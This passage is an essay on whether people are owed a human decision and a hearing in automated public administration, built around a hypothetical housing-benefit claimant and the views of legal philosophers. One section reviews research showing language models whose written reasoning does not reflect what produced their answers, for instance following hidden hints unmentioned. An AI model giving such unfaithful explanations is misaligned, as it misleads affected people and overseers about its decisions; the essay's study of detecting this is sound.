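Lobel's example of criminal records is better. Some laws entitle people to have old records cleared, and she quotes a proposal to move the administrative work from the individual to the state and its software. The state already holds the records, and people would no longer have to apply for something the law has granted them. A duty to automate would help Ruth similarly if it made the council average her wages for her. But to justify forbidding caseworkers to correct the result, the council would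 also need evidence that their corrections do more harm than good.

Lobel also cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide. She treats this as irrational, and it may be if the patients misjudged the risks. If they understood the risks and still wanted a doctor, calling them irrational assumes that only the medical result should matter to them, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher John Tasioulas, among others, rejects that assumption.

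### Who decides what a better decision is

Solove and Matsumi object to comparing human and machine decisions as if the machine made the same decision with less bias. Software needs information in a form it can process, so whatever is hard to measure tends to be left out, and this can change what the decision is about.

They give sentencing as an example. An algorithm can estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it can't determine how much that risk should count against him. Once there is an estimate, people argue about its accuracy and pay less attention to what he deserves or whether prison would make him worse. Similarly, a university that admitted students on grades and test scores alone would be highly consistent, but it would no longer look for unusual experience or a varied class.

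Judging success by the software's own target gives the software an unfair advantage over people who were aiming at several things. Huq would accept part of this. Solove and Matsumi quote him saying that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. But he counts some sentencing judgements as predictions that machines can make, while Solove and Matsumi see moral questions throughout sentencing. They therefore disagree partly about how many government decisions are just predictions.

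They also question whether consistency is always an improvement. A prejudiced algorithm can do to everyone the harm that a prejudiced official does only to the people who come before her. A council with inconsistent caseworkers might have stopped benefits for some four-weekly claimants but not others, whereas its software would stop them for all. But an error that affects everyone in the same way may be easier to find and fix.

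The same difficulty applies to Huq's substitute right, because someone has to certify that a machine is well calibrated. For housing benefit, the council could have experienced staff decide a sample of claims carefully and compare their results with the software's. The rule about averaging wages gives them a correct answer to look for. This still relies on human judgement, but to test the system rather than to check every case.

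Many other decisions have no such answer. Solove and Matsumi note that a person either committed a crime or did not, but that the proper length of a sentence depends on one's theory of punishment. Even when the outcome can be observed, certifiers may have to choose between standards. Huq himself points out that the common measures of false positives usually cannot all be made equal across racial groups, so a bail algorithm that is fair by one measure will be unfair by another. He calls this a question of equity, not accuracy. An industry standard can't settle it, and if the companies that sell the systems write the standard, they will in effect choose which defendants bear the errors.

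### Giving up the right without giving up on people

In his 2026 paper, Jeremias Adams-Prassl argues that no rationale justifies the right, but he still wants people to have a say. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), an earlier outline of his position, describes how people could be involved before, after and above the loop. They could help shape a system before anyone uses it, challenge individual decisions afterwards, and take part in regular reviews of its wider effects.

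He objects to the GDPR's Article 22 partly because he thinks a single rule cannot suit consumer credit, health care, public services and employment. European regulators and courts have disagreed even about when a decision counts as solely automated. He also argues that the technical research does not support a general ban, since human intervention can make matters worse.

Ruth could gain from each of his proposals. Claimants consulted beforehand might have told the council that many of them are paid every four weeks. A regular review might have shown that the software kept stopping these claimants' benefits. Huq's preference for audits fits with that kind of review. But he rejects a general right to have a person reconsider each decision, while Adams-Prassl keeps individual challenges as one of the safeguards.

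Adams-Prassl would also allow some targeted bans, such as one on automated dismissal. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, already requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If human review is as unreliable as he suggests, accuracy alone is a weak reason for such a rule. The rule makes more sense if it is meant to slow employers down, or if a person who loses her livelihood is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it.

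## Reasons, responsibility and exceptions to the rule

The claim that people are owed a decision by someone who can answer for it, even when a machine would decide more accurately, needs a defence that doesn't depend on accuracy. Tasioulas (2023) offers one in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He thinks debates about automated judging focus too much on whether a decision agrees with the law and too little on how it was reached. He is writing about replacing appeal judges, whose work is very different from that of a council's benefits office, so parts of his argument may not apply to Ruth.

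### How a decision comes to follow the law

Tasioulas starts from a deliberately narrow idea of the rule of law, taken from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws should be general, public, clear, fairly stable and free of contradictions. They should apply only to future conduct and never demand the impossible, and officials should act in line with the laws they have announced. Machines look most promising under this idea, because software doesn't get tired or take bribes.

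He then argues that the purpose of these requirements is to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their wants and habits, weigh the reasons for and against doing something, and act on the result. Ruth can plan around the law only if she can find out what it is and officials then apply it. Knowing that the council averages wages over the year, she can accept a job that pays every four weeks without worrying about her rent.

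A reliable machine could give her that much. But Tasioulas points out that we often care how a result comes about as well as what it is. Someone choosing a life partner has reason to choose for herself, even if her parents would choose better. He also borrows a comparison of two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes from trial and error and explains nothing, while the doctor who treats free citizens explains the illness, learns from the patient and waits for consent. Tasioulas thinks the slaves' doctor resembles a machine-learning system. The comparison doesn't fully separate the process from the result, because a doctor who learns from his patients probably also cures more of them.

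On his account, a machine judge would fall short in explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Tasioulas breaks explainability down into four questions:

1. Does an explanation of the decision exist?
2. Can the person affected get hold of it and understand it?
3. Does it justify the decision?
4. Did that justification bring the decision about?

Trade secrecy or complexity may mean that the answer to one of the first two questions is no. Even a clear explanation may not justify the result. In one experiment, a system that distinguished wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the pictures. A program called Lex Machina predicts the results of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Even if it predicts well, a law firm's name does not justify a ruling against its client. Finally, a system may produce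 a good legal justification that had nothing to do with the result, which Tasioulas calls a kind of "fool's gold".

The program that stopped Ruth's benefit fails only on justification. An explanation exists, she can understand it, and the mismatch in May did cause the stop. But the mismatch doesn't justify the stop, because the rules required the council to average her wages. A program that averaged them would pass on all four counts. Tasioulas accepts that older, rule-based software might satisfy his concerns about explanation, so this part of his case applies only to some machines.

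Large language models have the opposite weakness. If the council has one decide Ruth's case and write her a letter, the letter may be clear and cite the right rule but describe reasons that did not produce the decision. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the answer. They mostly study the "chain of thought", the working that a model writes out before it answers.

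Researchers often test a model's stated reasoning by including a hint towards one answer in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their working. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reordering multiple-choice options changed a model's answers but not its stated reasons, which suggests that the model sometimes justifies an answer it has already reached. Similarly, a claimant's address might influence the council's model towards a stop, while the letter mentioned only wages.

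Other experimenters change a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably wasn't needed to reach it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, which found that models often go on writing reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

The evidence is mixed. Two 2025 studies in the same review found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the researchers tested only one kind of hint. The reviews also disagree about the effect of model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful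 in the early experiments, whereas *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that unfaithfulness was a particular problem in larger models. Newer models may also behave differently from those tested.

If a model's written reasoning is most faithful when the model needs it to reach an answer, a long calculation may be safer than a quick judgement. Ruth's case involves a few figures and a suspicion, which a capable model could judge without writing anything down. If the reason in her letter wasn't the basis for the decision, she could refute it on appeal and the model might stop her benefit again and give a different reason.

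The council could check for this. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors given as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implied. The council would set Ruth's pay for May to £800, leave everything else unchanged and run the case again. If the model still stopped her benefit, the letter probably gave the wrong reason. The council should also try changing things that the letter left out, such as her address. The paper also suggests that developers could train models on such tests.

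In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany (2025) argues for a right to explanations that are intelligible to lay people and "authentic", meaning that they reflect what the system actually used. He admits that this may not yet be possible, in which case a council has to choose between giving up a sophisticated system and using one it can't properly explain.

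### Whether officials do any better

People also give reasons that were not their real ones. For this reason, Tasioulas concedes, critics may say he compared machines with ideal judges instead of actual ones. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal observes that where politics influences the courts, even a well-meaning judge's reasons may not reflect everything that led to the decision.

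American bail judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's violent offence. A judge would probably not write that down as a reason, and she may not have known it was affecting her. Researchers found the pattern only by comparing large numbers of decisions. Nobody can test a caseworker by giving her the same case twice with one figure changed, because she will remember the file.

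Tasioulas replies first that people can interpret one another better than they can interpret machines, since they share a human nature. That may help Ruth to follow what her caseworker says, but it didn't reveal what was influencing the bail judges. His second reply is that human judges could at least meet the ideal, so we can reasonably hope that they will. This hope is useful if the council acts on it, for instance by giving its staff time to write proper reasons, but it does little for a claimant whose officer has a minute for her file. Developers can also reasonably hope for models whose reasons are faithful, so hope alone doesn't distinguish human judges from models.

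The difference between people and machines in explaining decisions is smaller than Tasioulas suggests, and it depends heavily on the machine and the official. His case rests more on the other two values.

### Who answers for it

A decision-maker is answerable when others can ask her to justify a decision and hold her responsible for it. Tasioulas thinks a judge takes on this responsibility through three commitments: to follow the law, to make her decisions agree with it, and to stand by this particular decision as the one the law requires. Machines as we know them cannot reflect on whether to commit themselves to anything. So even a machine that applied the right rule for the right reason would not be answerable for the result.

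Tasioulas thinks answerability has intrinsic value, because someone who loses a case may value the judge's taking responsibility for the decision even if they are sure it was wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The offenders may have wanted someone to answer for the sentence, as Tasioulas believes, but they may also have hoped for a lighter sentence.

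One reply is that the people who designed, chose and approved the system can answer for it. Tasioulas calls this point "vitally important" but thinks answering for a system is different from answering for a decision. The head of the benefits office can tell Ruth that she approved software with a good record, but she can't say that she looked at Ruth's wages and concluded that Ruth had hidden income, because nobody did.

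For Ruth, though, the people who answer for the system may matter more. Someone made the mistake of choosing to compare monthly totals long before May, and an officer who confirmed her result while working through a queue would be the wrong person to ask about that choice. Tasioulas describes responsibility for a system as diffuse, because its designers are responsible to everyone it affects. How diffuse it is depends partly on how the council organises its work. The council could name the manager responsible for the comparison rule and require that manager to reply when a claimant challenges it.

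Even when no individual made the decision, the council can give reasons, reopen the case, pay compensation and change its software. Ruth still lacks a person who will answer for the judgement about her, but an appeal can provide one later. An officer who reads her file and upholds the stop takes responsibility for the decision, and she can then ask him to defend it. If the aim is to have someone answerable, the council doesn't need an officer to review every decision before it takes effect, though Ruth has to wait until the appeal for her answer.

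Making an official responsible for a decision lets people know whom to blame, but it doesn't ensure that the official has judged anything. Under Italy's 2025 AI law, which Shany discusses, final responsibility always lies with the public official, and judges who use AI remain responsible for their decisions. Stern describes a Chinese platform called Phoenix, which can draft a judgment for a judge to review and sign. Courts have reportedly used it in more than 15,000 cases. She warns that a tool may shape the result even if courts class it as mere support. If nobody knows what standards the tool applied, it's doubtful whether the published law decided the case. A judge who signs such a draft is answerable in Tasioulas's sense only if she has worked out for herself that it is right.

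### Being bound by the same rules

Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean a relationship in which officials and citizens recognise each other as able to act on reasons. Citizens guide their conduct by the same public rules that officials use to make decisions. He sees this most clearly in a trial, where the parties argue that they kept the law and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered their arguments.

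The council broke this relationship with Ruth when its software applied a monthly comparison she had never heard of instead of the averaging rule she relied on. But a caseworker with a private rule of thumb would have broken it too, and software that averaged her wages would repair most of the damage. The only thing it would not provide is an official who understands the rule as Ruth does, and the value of that is much harder to assess.

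Stern points out that jurors don't explain their verdicts and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions, yet people accept the verdicts anyway. She suggests that the trouble with automated decisions may therefore be the lack of a human and moral framework rather than the lack of an explanation. Tasioulas thinks juries widen reciprocity because they bring ordinary citizens into judging. If so, reciprocity depends partly on who decides, and a machine could not provide it just by giving better explanations. The argument may do little to persuade someone who doesn't already value being judged by fellow citizens.

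Tasioulas treats the loss of these values as a reason against replacing judges with machines, but not a conclusive one. He wants people to weigh it against gains in consistency and efficiency for each proposal, and he accepts that reciprocity may lose all its value if the decisions are systematically wrong. He doesn't say how much weight each consideration should get.

Averaging Ruth's wages is arithmetic, and it's hard to see what she gains from having a person take responsibility for the result. But marking her file as probable undeclared income comes close to accusing her of dishonesty. If the council means to accuse her, she has a much better claim to have a person make the accusation and defend it.

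### When the rule itself gives the wrong result

So far the law has favored Ruth. Sometimes a person needs an official to make an exception to the rule, and lawyers distinguish two grounds for doing so.

Equity corrects a rule when it works against its own purpose. Aristotle explained that this is necessary because lawmakers can't foresee every case, so a rule may produce results that its reasons don't support. Suppose Ruth's scheme had no averaging rule and stopped benefit in any month when a claimant received more than £1,000. Ruth is paid £800 every four weeks, which comes to £10,400 a year. A colleague on the same annual wage, paid by the calendar month, would receive about £867 each time and never reach the limit. Ruth would lose her benefit in May because two of her paydays fall in that month, although the limit was meant to exclude people who earn more.

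Mercy is leniency out of compassion, and a person may need it when the rule and its purpose both count against her. Suppose Ruth really had failed to declare some overtime while her mother was dying, and the council could take the whole overpayment out of her next benefit payment. The rule would be serving its purpose, so she could only ask the council to let her pay the money back slowly.

Lord Sales (2021), a UK Supreme Court judge, worries in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* that coded rules leave no room for exceptions or mercy. He borrows Richard Susskind's example of the card game Patience, in which someone playing with a real pack can try a move outside the rules, but the computer version won't allow it. Sales fears that people will feel subject to a machine with which they cannot plead extenuating circumstances. He also cites Malcolm Bull, who argues that mercy makes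 the rule of the powerful more acceptable to the vulnerable and wants to program a capacity for it into machines.

Sales was mainly discussing simple algorithms. He accepted that later AI might recognise hard cases and refer them to people, or decide them as well as a judge could. Language models have since weakened part of his objection, because they can read a letter about a dying mother, a circumstance the form has no box for. They might still weigh it badly, and the council would have to let them depart from the rule.

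In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), describes the underlying belief that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns across a population, while the law has traditionally drawn its authority from careful study of the person.

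This is persuasive against a system that suspects Ruth because other claimants with mismatched records were dishonest. But as Huq argued, a program can also use facts about the individual, and human judgement relies on generalisations too. A caseworker can, however, notice that a fact nobody thought to list matters in this case. This advantage is more modest than the one Binns claims for human judgement, but it's easier to defend.

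Discretion can also make decisions inconsistent. Tasioulas repeats a finding that Sunstein and his co-authors use against discretion: among American judges who were randomly assigned asylum applications, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An official who treats every case as unique may never notice that he is treating similar people differently.

Tasioulas answers that a departure from a rule isn't arbitrary when there is an objective reason for it and the official reliably responds to that reason. If an officer pays Ruth because her two paydays result only from how the dates fell, and refuses a claimant who really has earned more, the difference in results is justified. This is right, but it depends on officials responding reliably, which is a question of fact, and only a minority of the bail judges seem to have done so.

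A council could find out which kind of officers it has by asking them to record the reason for each exception, then looking for other claimants to whom the same reason applied. If one officer excused Ruth's May wages and another refused a claimant with the same pay pattern, at least one of them was wrong. Once the council accepts an officer's reason, it can write that reason into the rules and the software.

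Mercy like this is harder to check. One officer might give Ruth twelve months to repay while a colleague gives someone in the same position eighteen, and the rules allow both. Tasioulas notes that people's intuitions differ on whether such variation wrongs anyone. He also points out that rules can include mercy, as sentencing guidelines do when they treat repentance as a ground for leniency. A benefits scheme could list a recent bereavement as a ground for slower repayment, and software could apply that rule. Officers would still need discretion to deal with troubles that nobody had listed. Claimants are likely to know about these before the council does, which is a reason to let them bring their cases to an officer instead of having him read every file.

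### A human right to a human decision

Shany would go further and have international human rights law protect a right to a human decision. His *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the idea to a 1978 French law that forbade certain decisions about human conduct based solely on automated profiling. The EU adopted a version of it in 1995, and an African Union treaty with a similar right came into force in 2023. He says a human right must belong to everyone, nobody can forfeit it, and states must have a duty to protect it. In 2023 he thought the right to a human decision was well on its way to becoming one.

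Shany's main argument in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* is about dignity. He says that the power to decide someone's fate implies a position above them, so automated decisions may suggest that machines rank higher than people. He also objects that algorithms deal with people's "data shadows" instead of whole persons. The point about rank seems weak where software applies a council's rule, because the council still holds the power. It is stronger when staff tell Ruth that they can't change what the computer has decided, because they are then deferring to the computer too.

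The right he proposed in 2025 is narrower than that argument might suggest. It would cover decisions with serious consequences, including those about welfare, immigration, jobs, credit and health care, as well as automated recommendations that staff routinely follow. AI could still be used in these cases with effective human oversight, or arguably with an accessible appeal to a person who can meaningfully reconsider the result. Governments could still automate parking fines or tax calculations, and cost could justify other exceptions.

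This makes the right practical, but it fits awkwardly with the dignity argument. If being under a machine's authority humiliates Ruth, an appeal does nothing about the weeks before anyone hears it. Shany's proposal makes more sense if the indignity is having no way out of that authority.

The GDPR lets an organisation make a solely automated decision if the person explicitly agrees, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. Shany thinks these exceptions are too generous for a human right, partly because companies can manipulate people into agreeing. In criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, he would not let consent alone justify leaving the decision to an algorithm. In other cases he would usually respect a clear preference for AI, and he accepts that many people may have one.

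Shany also wants a right to deal with a person in some situations where nobody is making a decision, such as teaching and medical care. He thinks people lose empathy, humour and friendship when a machine takes over, and that some will feel this as a kind of social deprivation. He concedes that this right does not yet have broad political support. The relationships he would protect include the one between a welfare officer and a recipient. A written appeal could give Ruth a human decision without giving her a person to talk to.

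## Whether being heard matters when the outcome stays the same

Suppose Ruth does get a hearing, a chance to put her case to whoever decides it, usually in person but sometimes in writing. An officer listens to her for half an hour, and the council then makes the decision it would have made anyway. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether she has gained anything.

### Weighing a hearing by the errors it prevents

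American courts usually decide how much of a hearing the government owes someone by applying a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law", meaning a fair procedure, and disability benefits count as property for this purpose.

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 because of chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to tell him that he seemed to have recovered. After considering his written reply, the agency decided that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards, but claimants waited more than a year for the result. He argued that he should have had the hearing before the payments stopped.

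The Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take it wrongly, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people might have nothing to live on while they waited. But disability benefits aren't based on need, and most disability cases depend on medical evidence that doctors can put in writing. The Court added that money spent on protecting people who are probably not entitled to benefits may leave less for people who are.

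The Court didn't put numbers on any of this, but invented ones show how the test works. Suppose Ruth's council is thinking of interviewing every claimant before it stops a payment. A wrongful stop costs the claimant £5,000 on average. Interviews would reduce the share of stops that are wrong by 2 percentage points, and each would cost £150. The benefit per case is:

0.02 × £5,000 = £100

At £150 each, interviews in 1,000 cases would cost the council £150,000. They would prevent 20 wrongful stops, which together would have cost claimants £100,000. Because the interviews would cost more than they would save, the council owes nobody an interview.

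Being heard may also be worth something to a claimant apart from any error it prevents. If it is worth more than £50, the interviews are worth more than they cost. At £60, for example, each £150 interview produces £160 of value. Everyone the council interviews gains the £60 of value, including people who rightly lose their benefit, whereas the £100 from preventing errors is an average of large gains to a few.

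If the software improved until interviews prevented no errors, the £100 would disappear and the £60 would remain. That £60 would no longer justify a £150 interview, though it might justify a £40 phone call. So someone can believe that being heard has value of its own and still think the council is right to save its money.

Real figures are much harder to find. In Eldridge's case, estimates of how often reviewers reversed decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions the parties counted. The Court also judged procedures by how they work in most cases, so a claimant with unusual circumstances can lose because most other claimants don't need a hearing. In dissent, Justice Brennan called the majority's view of Eldridge's loss speculative. After the payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on the family's home, the family lost their furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their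 children slept in one bed.

Ruth's housing benefit depends on need, like the payments in *Goldberg*, but her two paydays are as easy to document as an X-ray. By the Court's reasoning, she has a strong claim to respond before the money stops, but a weaker claim to do so in person. Automation may also change the balance. *Adaptable Due Process* notes that American welfare agencies now end people's benefits through automated decisions that are hard to challenge, and that recipients with jobs may have to miss work to attend a hearing.

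The Court in *Mathews* balanced interests, but it also repeated that some kind of hearing must come before anyone finally loses property. The balancing therefore decided when Eldridge could have a full hearing, not whether he could have one. But the Court did not explain why people are owed a hearing at all. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised it for concentrating on technique instead of asking what values due process serves.

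### Dignity and having a view of one's own

The encyclopedia entry *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil* quotes two reasons for hearings that Justice Felix Frankfurter gave in a 1951 case. He knew of no better way to arrive at the truth, or to create the feeling that justice has been done. Both are effects of a hearing, and a council could in principle produce them by other means. It could also create the feeling with a sham hearing.

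Several American scholars have looked for a reason to hear people that doesn't depend on the effects. Laurence Tribe argued that consulting people about what will happen to them is part of treating them as persons rather than things. Frank Michelman observed that someone may value having taken part in a decision about herself even if it goes as badly as possible and nothing she said made a difference. Mashaw later looked for a theory of due process based on dignity. These dignitary theories, as they are called, explain why Ruth might resent a correct decision that nobody discussed with her, but the council can't work out from "dignity" alone whether it owes her a lawyer, an interview or a box on a form.

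In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks other philosophers have paid too much attention to the form of laws, such as whether they are clear and public, and too little to what happens in court. When lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay called for the rule of law, they wanted hearings. Waldron complains that his predecessor H. L. A. Hart described courts only by their output, authoritative rulings on whether someone has broken a rule. A tribunal that never let the accused speak would fit that description.

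Waldron would forbid the government to impose any serious loss on a person without a procedure that meets ten requirements. They include an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, a chance to challenge witnesses and present evidence, and reasons that respond to what the person argued. He thinks law should treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Applying a rule to a person therefore differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, which has no such view to consider. If the council stops Ruth's benefit on payroll data alone, it treats her much as it would treat the house, even if the data justified the stop.

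Waldron also wants people to be able to argue about what the rules mean. Suppose Ruth's employer paid her a one-off sum for training a colleague, and she argues that it shouldn't count as wages because the scheme ignores similar payments. She is proposing a reading of the rules, which she couldn't do on a form that accepts only corrected figures. Waldron admits that such arguments make the law less predictable, which harms claimants who planned around the old reading.

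His ten requirements come from courts, and meeting all of them could cost the council more than the benefit in dispute. But he calls the list preliminary and accepts that the way people present their case may vary. His argument strongly supports giving Ruth a chance to respond, though it offers less support for any particular format.

### A right to a hearing even when hearings don't help

In *The Easy Core Case for Judicial Review*, Harel and Kahana defend judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws that violate people's rights, as necessary to protect a right to a hearing. Its supporters usually say that judges protect rights better than legislatures do, but Harel and Kahana argue that defences such as this one, which rely on good consequences, are bound to fail.

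Eylon and Harel, in *The Right to Judicial Review*, accept that on this view judicial review would be justified even if it protected rights less well overall. *The real case for judicial review* describes the purpose of review as hearing grievances, whether justified or unjustified. If the same reasoning applies to a council, both Ruth and a claimant who is lying have a right to be heard, even if interviews prevent no errors.

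Estlund (2015), in *Comments on Alon Harel, Why Law Matters*, separates three parts of the hearing Harel describes. The person may voice a grievance, the authorities must justify their decision to her, and they must reconsider it. Estlund finds it suspicious that these are just the features one would choose to find mistakes, when Harel says that finding mistakes isn't the point. He compares Harel to someone who argues for a right to screening, medicine and hospital treatment but insists that the right has nothing to do with health. He also asks why, if accuracy doesn't matter, the court shouldn't listen carefully and then toss a coin.

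The coin is a serious problem for the view that a hearing's value has nothing to do with getting the answer right. Estlund prefers a mixed account, which he illustrates with jury trials. Much of what happens in a trial makes sense only as a search for the truth, but some rules, such as those excluding improperly obtained evidence, hinder that search. A trial's tendency to reach correct verdicts can be part of its justification even if a more accurate method is available. On this account, the council may keep interviews that are slightly less accurate than software, but it can't ignore whether they help it reach correct decisions at all.

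### Whether procedural rights only protect other rights

Sceptics think a hearing has no value apart from its effect on the outcome. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander took up the question in *The Relationship Between Procedural Due Process and Substantive Constitutional Rights* (1987), and in 1998 he asked whether procedural rights are just substantive rights in another form. A substantive right is a right to a thing itself, such as Ruth's right to her benefit. Any way of deciding her claim carries some risk that she will wrongly lose that benefit. On a derivative view like the one Alexander explores, her right to a fair procedure is a right not to face too much of that risk, so she has no complaint if software protects her as well as an interview would.

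This fits much of what people believe about procedure. They expect more procedure before a prison sentence than before a parking fine, because a mistake would be worse. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, approaches that problem through criminal trials. He argues that innocent people have a right not to be convicted, but no right to the most accurate trial possible. Suppose juries of 25 would be slightly more accurate than juries of 12 but much more expensive. If innocent people had a right to the most accurate trial, every trial with 12 jurors would violate it, and a society could never build a road while more spending would improve its courts. Dworkin also denies that a society may choose its trial procedures purely by comparing the suffering of those it wrongly convicts with the money it saves.

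His objection depends on a distinction between two harms. "Bare harm" is what a punishment does to someone whether or not it is just, such as causing pain or ruining plans. "Moral harm" is the further injury of being treated unjustly, which a person can suffer without knowing it. If a country executes a sick old man for treason he didn't commit, he may lose very little life, but the moral harm is great. A society that refuses to frame innocent people even when it would be useful already recognises moral harm, so it is inconsistent if it ignores that harm when deciding how careful its trials should be.

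Dworkin concludes that people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight, and a right to have that weight applied consistently. He extends both rights to civil cases. The second might help Ruth more. If the council interviews landlords before fining them £2,000 but won't interview claimants before a stop that could cost them £5,000, she can object to the inconsistency without proving what the correct weight is.

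Counting moral harm can also reverse the result of the interview calculation. If the injustice of a wrongful stop counts for another £3,000, the benefit of an interview rises to 0.02 × £8,000, or £160. Dworkin would not put a price on injustice like this, and the rights in his theory set a minimum that general savings can't override.

| What the council counts | Benefit if interviews cut errors by 2 points | Benefit if they cut no errors |
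|---|---|---|
| The claimant's loss | £100 | £0 |
| The loss and the moral harm of a wrongful stop | £160 | £0 |
| The loss and a separate value of being heard | £160 | £60 |

The moral harm of errors and the value of being heard both justify interviews at £150 each, as long as the interviews prevent errors. If they prevent none, only the value of being heard justifies them. Someone who feels that the Court's test leaves something out may therefore be thinking of how unjust the errors are, which is no reason to keep a hearing that corrects none.

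### Two councils with the same results

Philosophers can test whether being heard has value apart from its effect on results by comparing two imaginary councils, Ashby and Barton. Both reach the same result for every claimant on the same day and give the same reasons, but only Ashby invites claimants to object before it decides and has an officer consider what they say. If there is any reason to prefer Ashby, then results are not all that matters.

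One clear case in which being heard matters even though the outcome stays the same would refute the view that only results count. It would not show how much a hearing is worth, or that anyone has a right to one. It also would not show that the listener has to be a person, since Ashby could use software to consider objections.

Most people would probably choose Ashby, but their choice is weaker evidence than it seems, because they know from experience that offices make mistakes and that objections sometimes correct them. A reader can accept that Barton is just as accurate and still feel uneasy about it out of habit, the way someone might want railings on a bridge after hearing that nobody ever falls off.

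"The same results" can also mean two things. The results may be the same only because nobody showed Ashby's officer a mistake this year, though he would have changed a decision if someone had. Ashby's claimants then had protection they happened not to need, and Alexander can explain why they would want it. Or the results may be the same because the software cannot be wrong. It is then hard to say what the officer is listening for, and the hearing looks more like a performance as the example leaves less chance of correcting an error.

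In a different version, a claimant hid a second income, the evidence is conclusive, and she admits it. If she should still have a chance to speak before the payments stop, the reason can't be to correct an error, but it might be to allow for mercy. She may hope that the council will let her repay slowly, in which case the hearing is still about the outcome.

The comparison may be more revealing if Ashby is slightly less accurate than Barton. Suppose Ashby's officers give way to persuasive claimants and get five more decisions wrong in every 1,000. At £5,000 each, these errors cost an average of £25 per claimant. Someone who accepts those figures and still chooses Ashby isn't relying on a hidden belief that hearings improve accuracy. Eylon and Harel's position commits them to something like this choice, at least for judicial review. Huq, who rejects participation as a ground for a human decision,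 would presumably choose Barton. Many people might choose Ashby at five extra errors and Barton at fifty, which would suggest that they value being heard, but not without limit.

Psychologists have run experiments on whether people want to be heard even when it won't change the outcome. Those experiments can show how much people care about being heard, but that doesn't settle whether a council owes them a hearing.

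### Part of respect, or good in itself

A hearing seems to matter only when the decision concerns the person being heard and the official is really listening. Ruth gains nothing if an official calls her in to hear her opinion on a stranger's parking fine, and very little if he lets her talk about her own benefit while he reads his email. So a hearing doesn't seem to be good in itself, because then it would be worth something wherever it happened.

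The value of being heard is therefore better described as "constitutive" than "intrinsic". If hearing Ruth is part of treating her with respect, it isn't worth much without the other parts, just as keeping a friend's secrets doesn't make you a good friend if you never speak to her.

This also helps to answer Estlund. Taking Ruth's reasons seriously involves being willing to act on them, so an official who listens and then tosses a coin hasn't taken them seriously. A respectful hearing will therefore have many features of a good search for errors, even if the council owes it to her out of respect and not because of the number of errors it finds. But this answer is incomplete. Estlund points out that judges raise arguments the person bringing the case never thought of, and that outsiders may submit others on her behalf. A concern for the right answer explains these practices, while respect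 for her point of view doesn't.

A sceptic can also deny that respect requires a hearing. Perhaps the council respects Ruth by paying her the right amount on time and leaving her alone. Many people feel no insult when a tax office calculates their refund without asking them, but they may feel differently when it accuses them of evasion. So a hearing may matter more to respect in some decisions than in others, and the case for one is strongest where the council takes something away or accuses someone of wrongdoing.

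### A hearing that cannot change anything

Estlund imagines a panel of court reporters who listen to a complaint, show that they have understood it, and then read out a justification that judges wrote in advance. The complainant has spoken and received reasons, but no one who heard her could be swayed by what she said. Waldron would find this inadequate too, because he requires a tribunal to attend to the evidence and give reasons that respond to the arguments.

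Ruth's council could come close to this without meaning to. If managers tell an appeals officer to uphold every stop that the software marks as certain, his sympathetic half-hour with Ruth may be worse than no hearing, because it wastes her time and deceives her about whether what she says can change the decision. Dworkin thinks it is worse to frame an innocent man than to convict him by mistake, partly because framing him involves a lie, which insults him. The same reason counts against a pretended hearing, although the harm is much smaller.

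An honest hearing can still be worth having when the result is fixed. Suppose the government abolishes Ruth's benefit altogether. An officer tells her at the start that he can't restore it, explains why it ended, and writes down what she says about the effect on her. Calling this an appeal would be misleading, because nobody reconsiders the decision. But she might reasonably value being heard and given the reasons, much as a patient may want a doctor to talk through a diagnosis that nobody can change.

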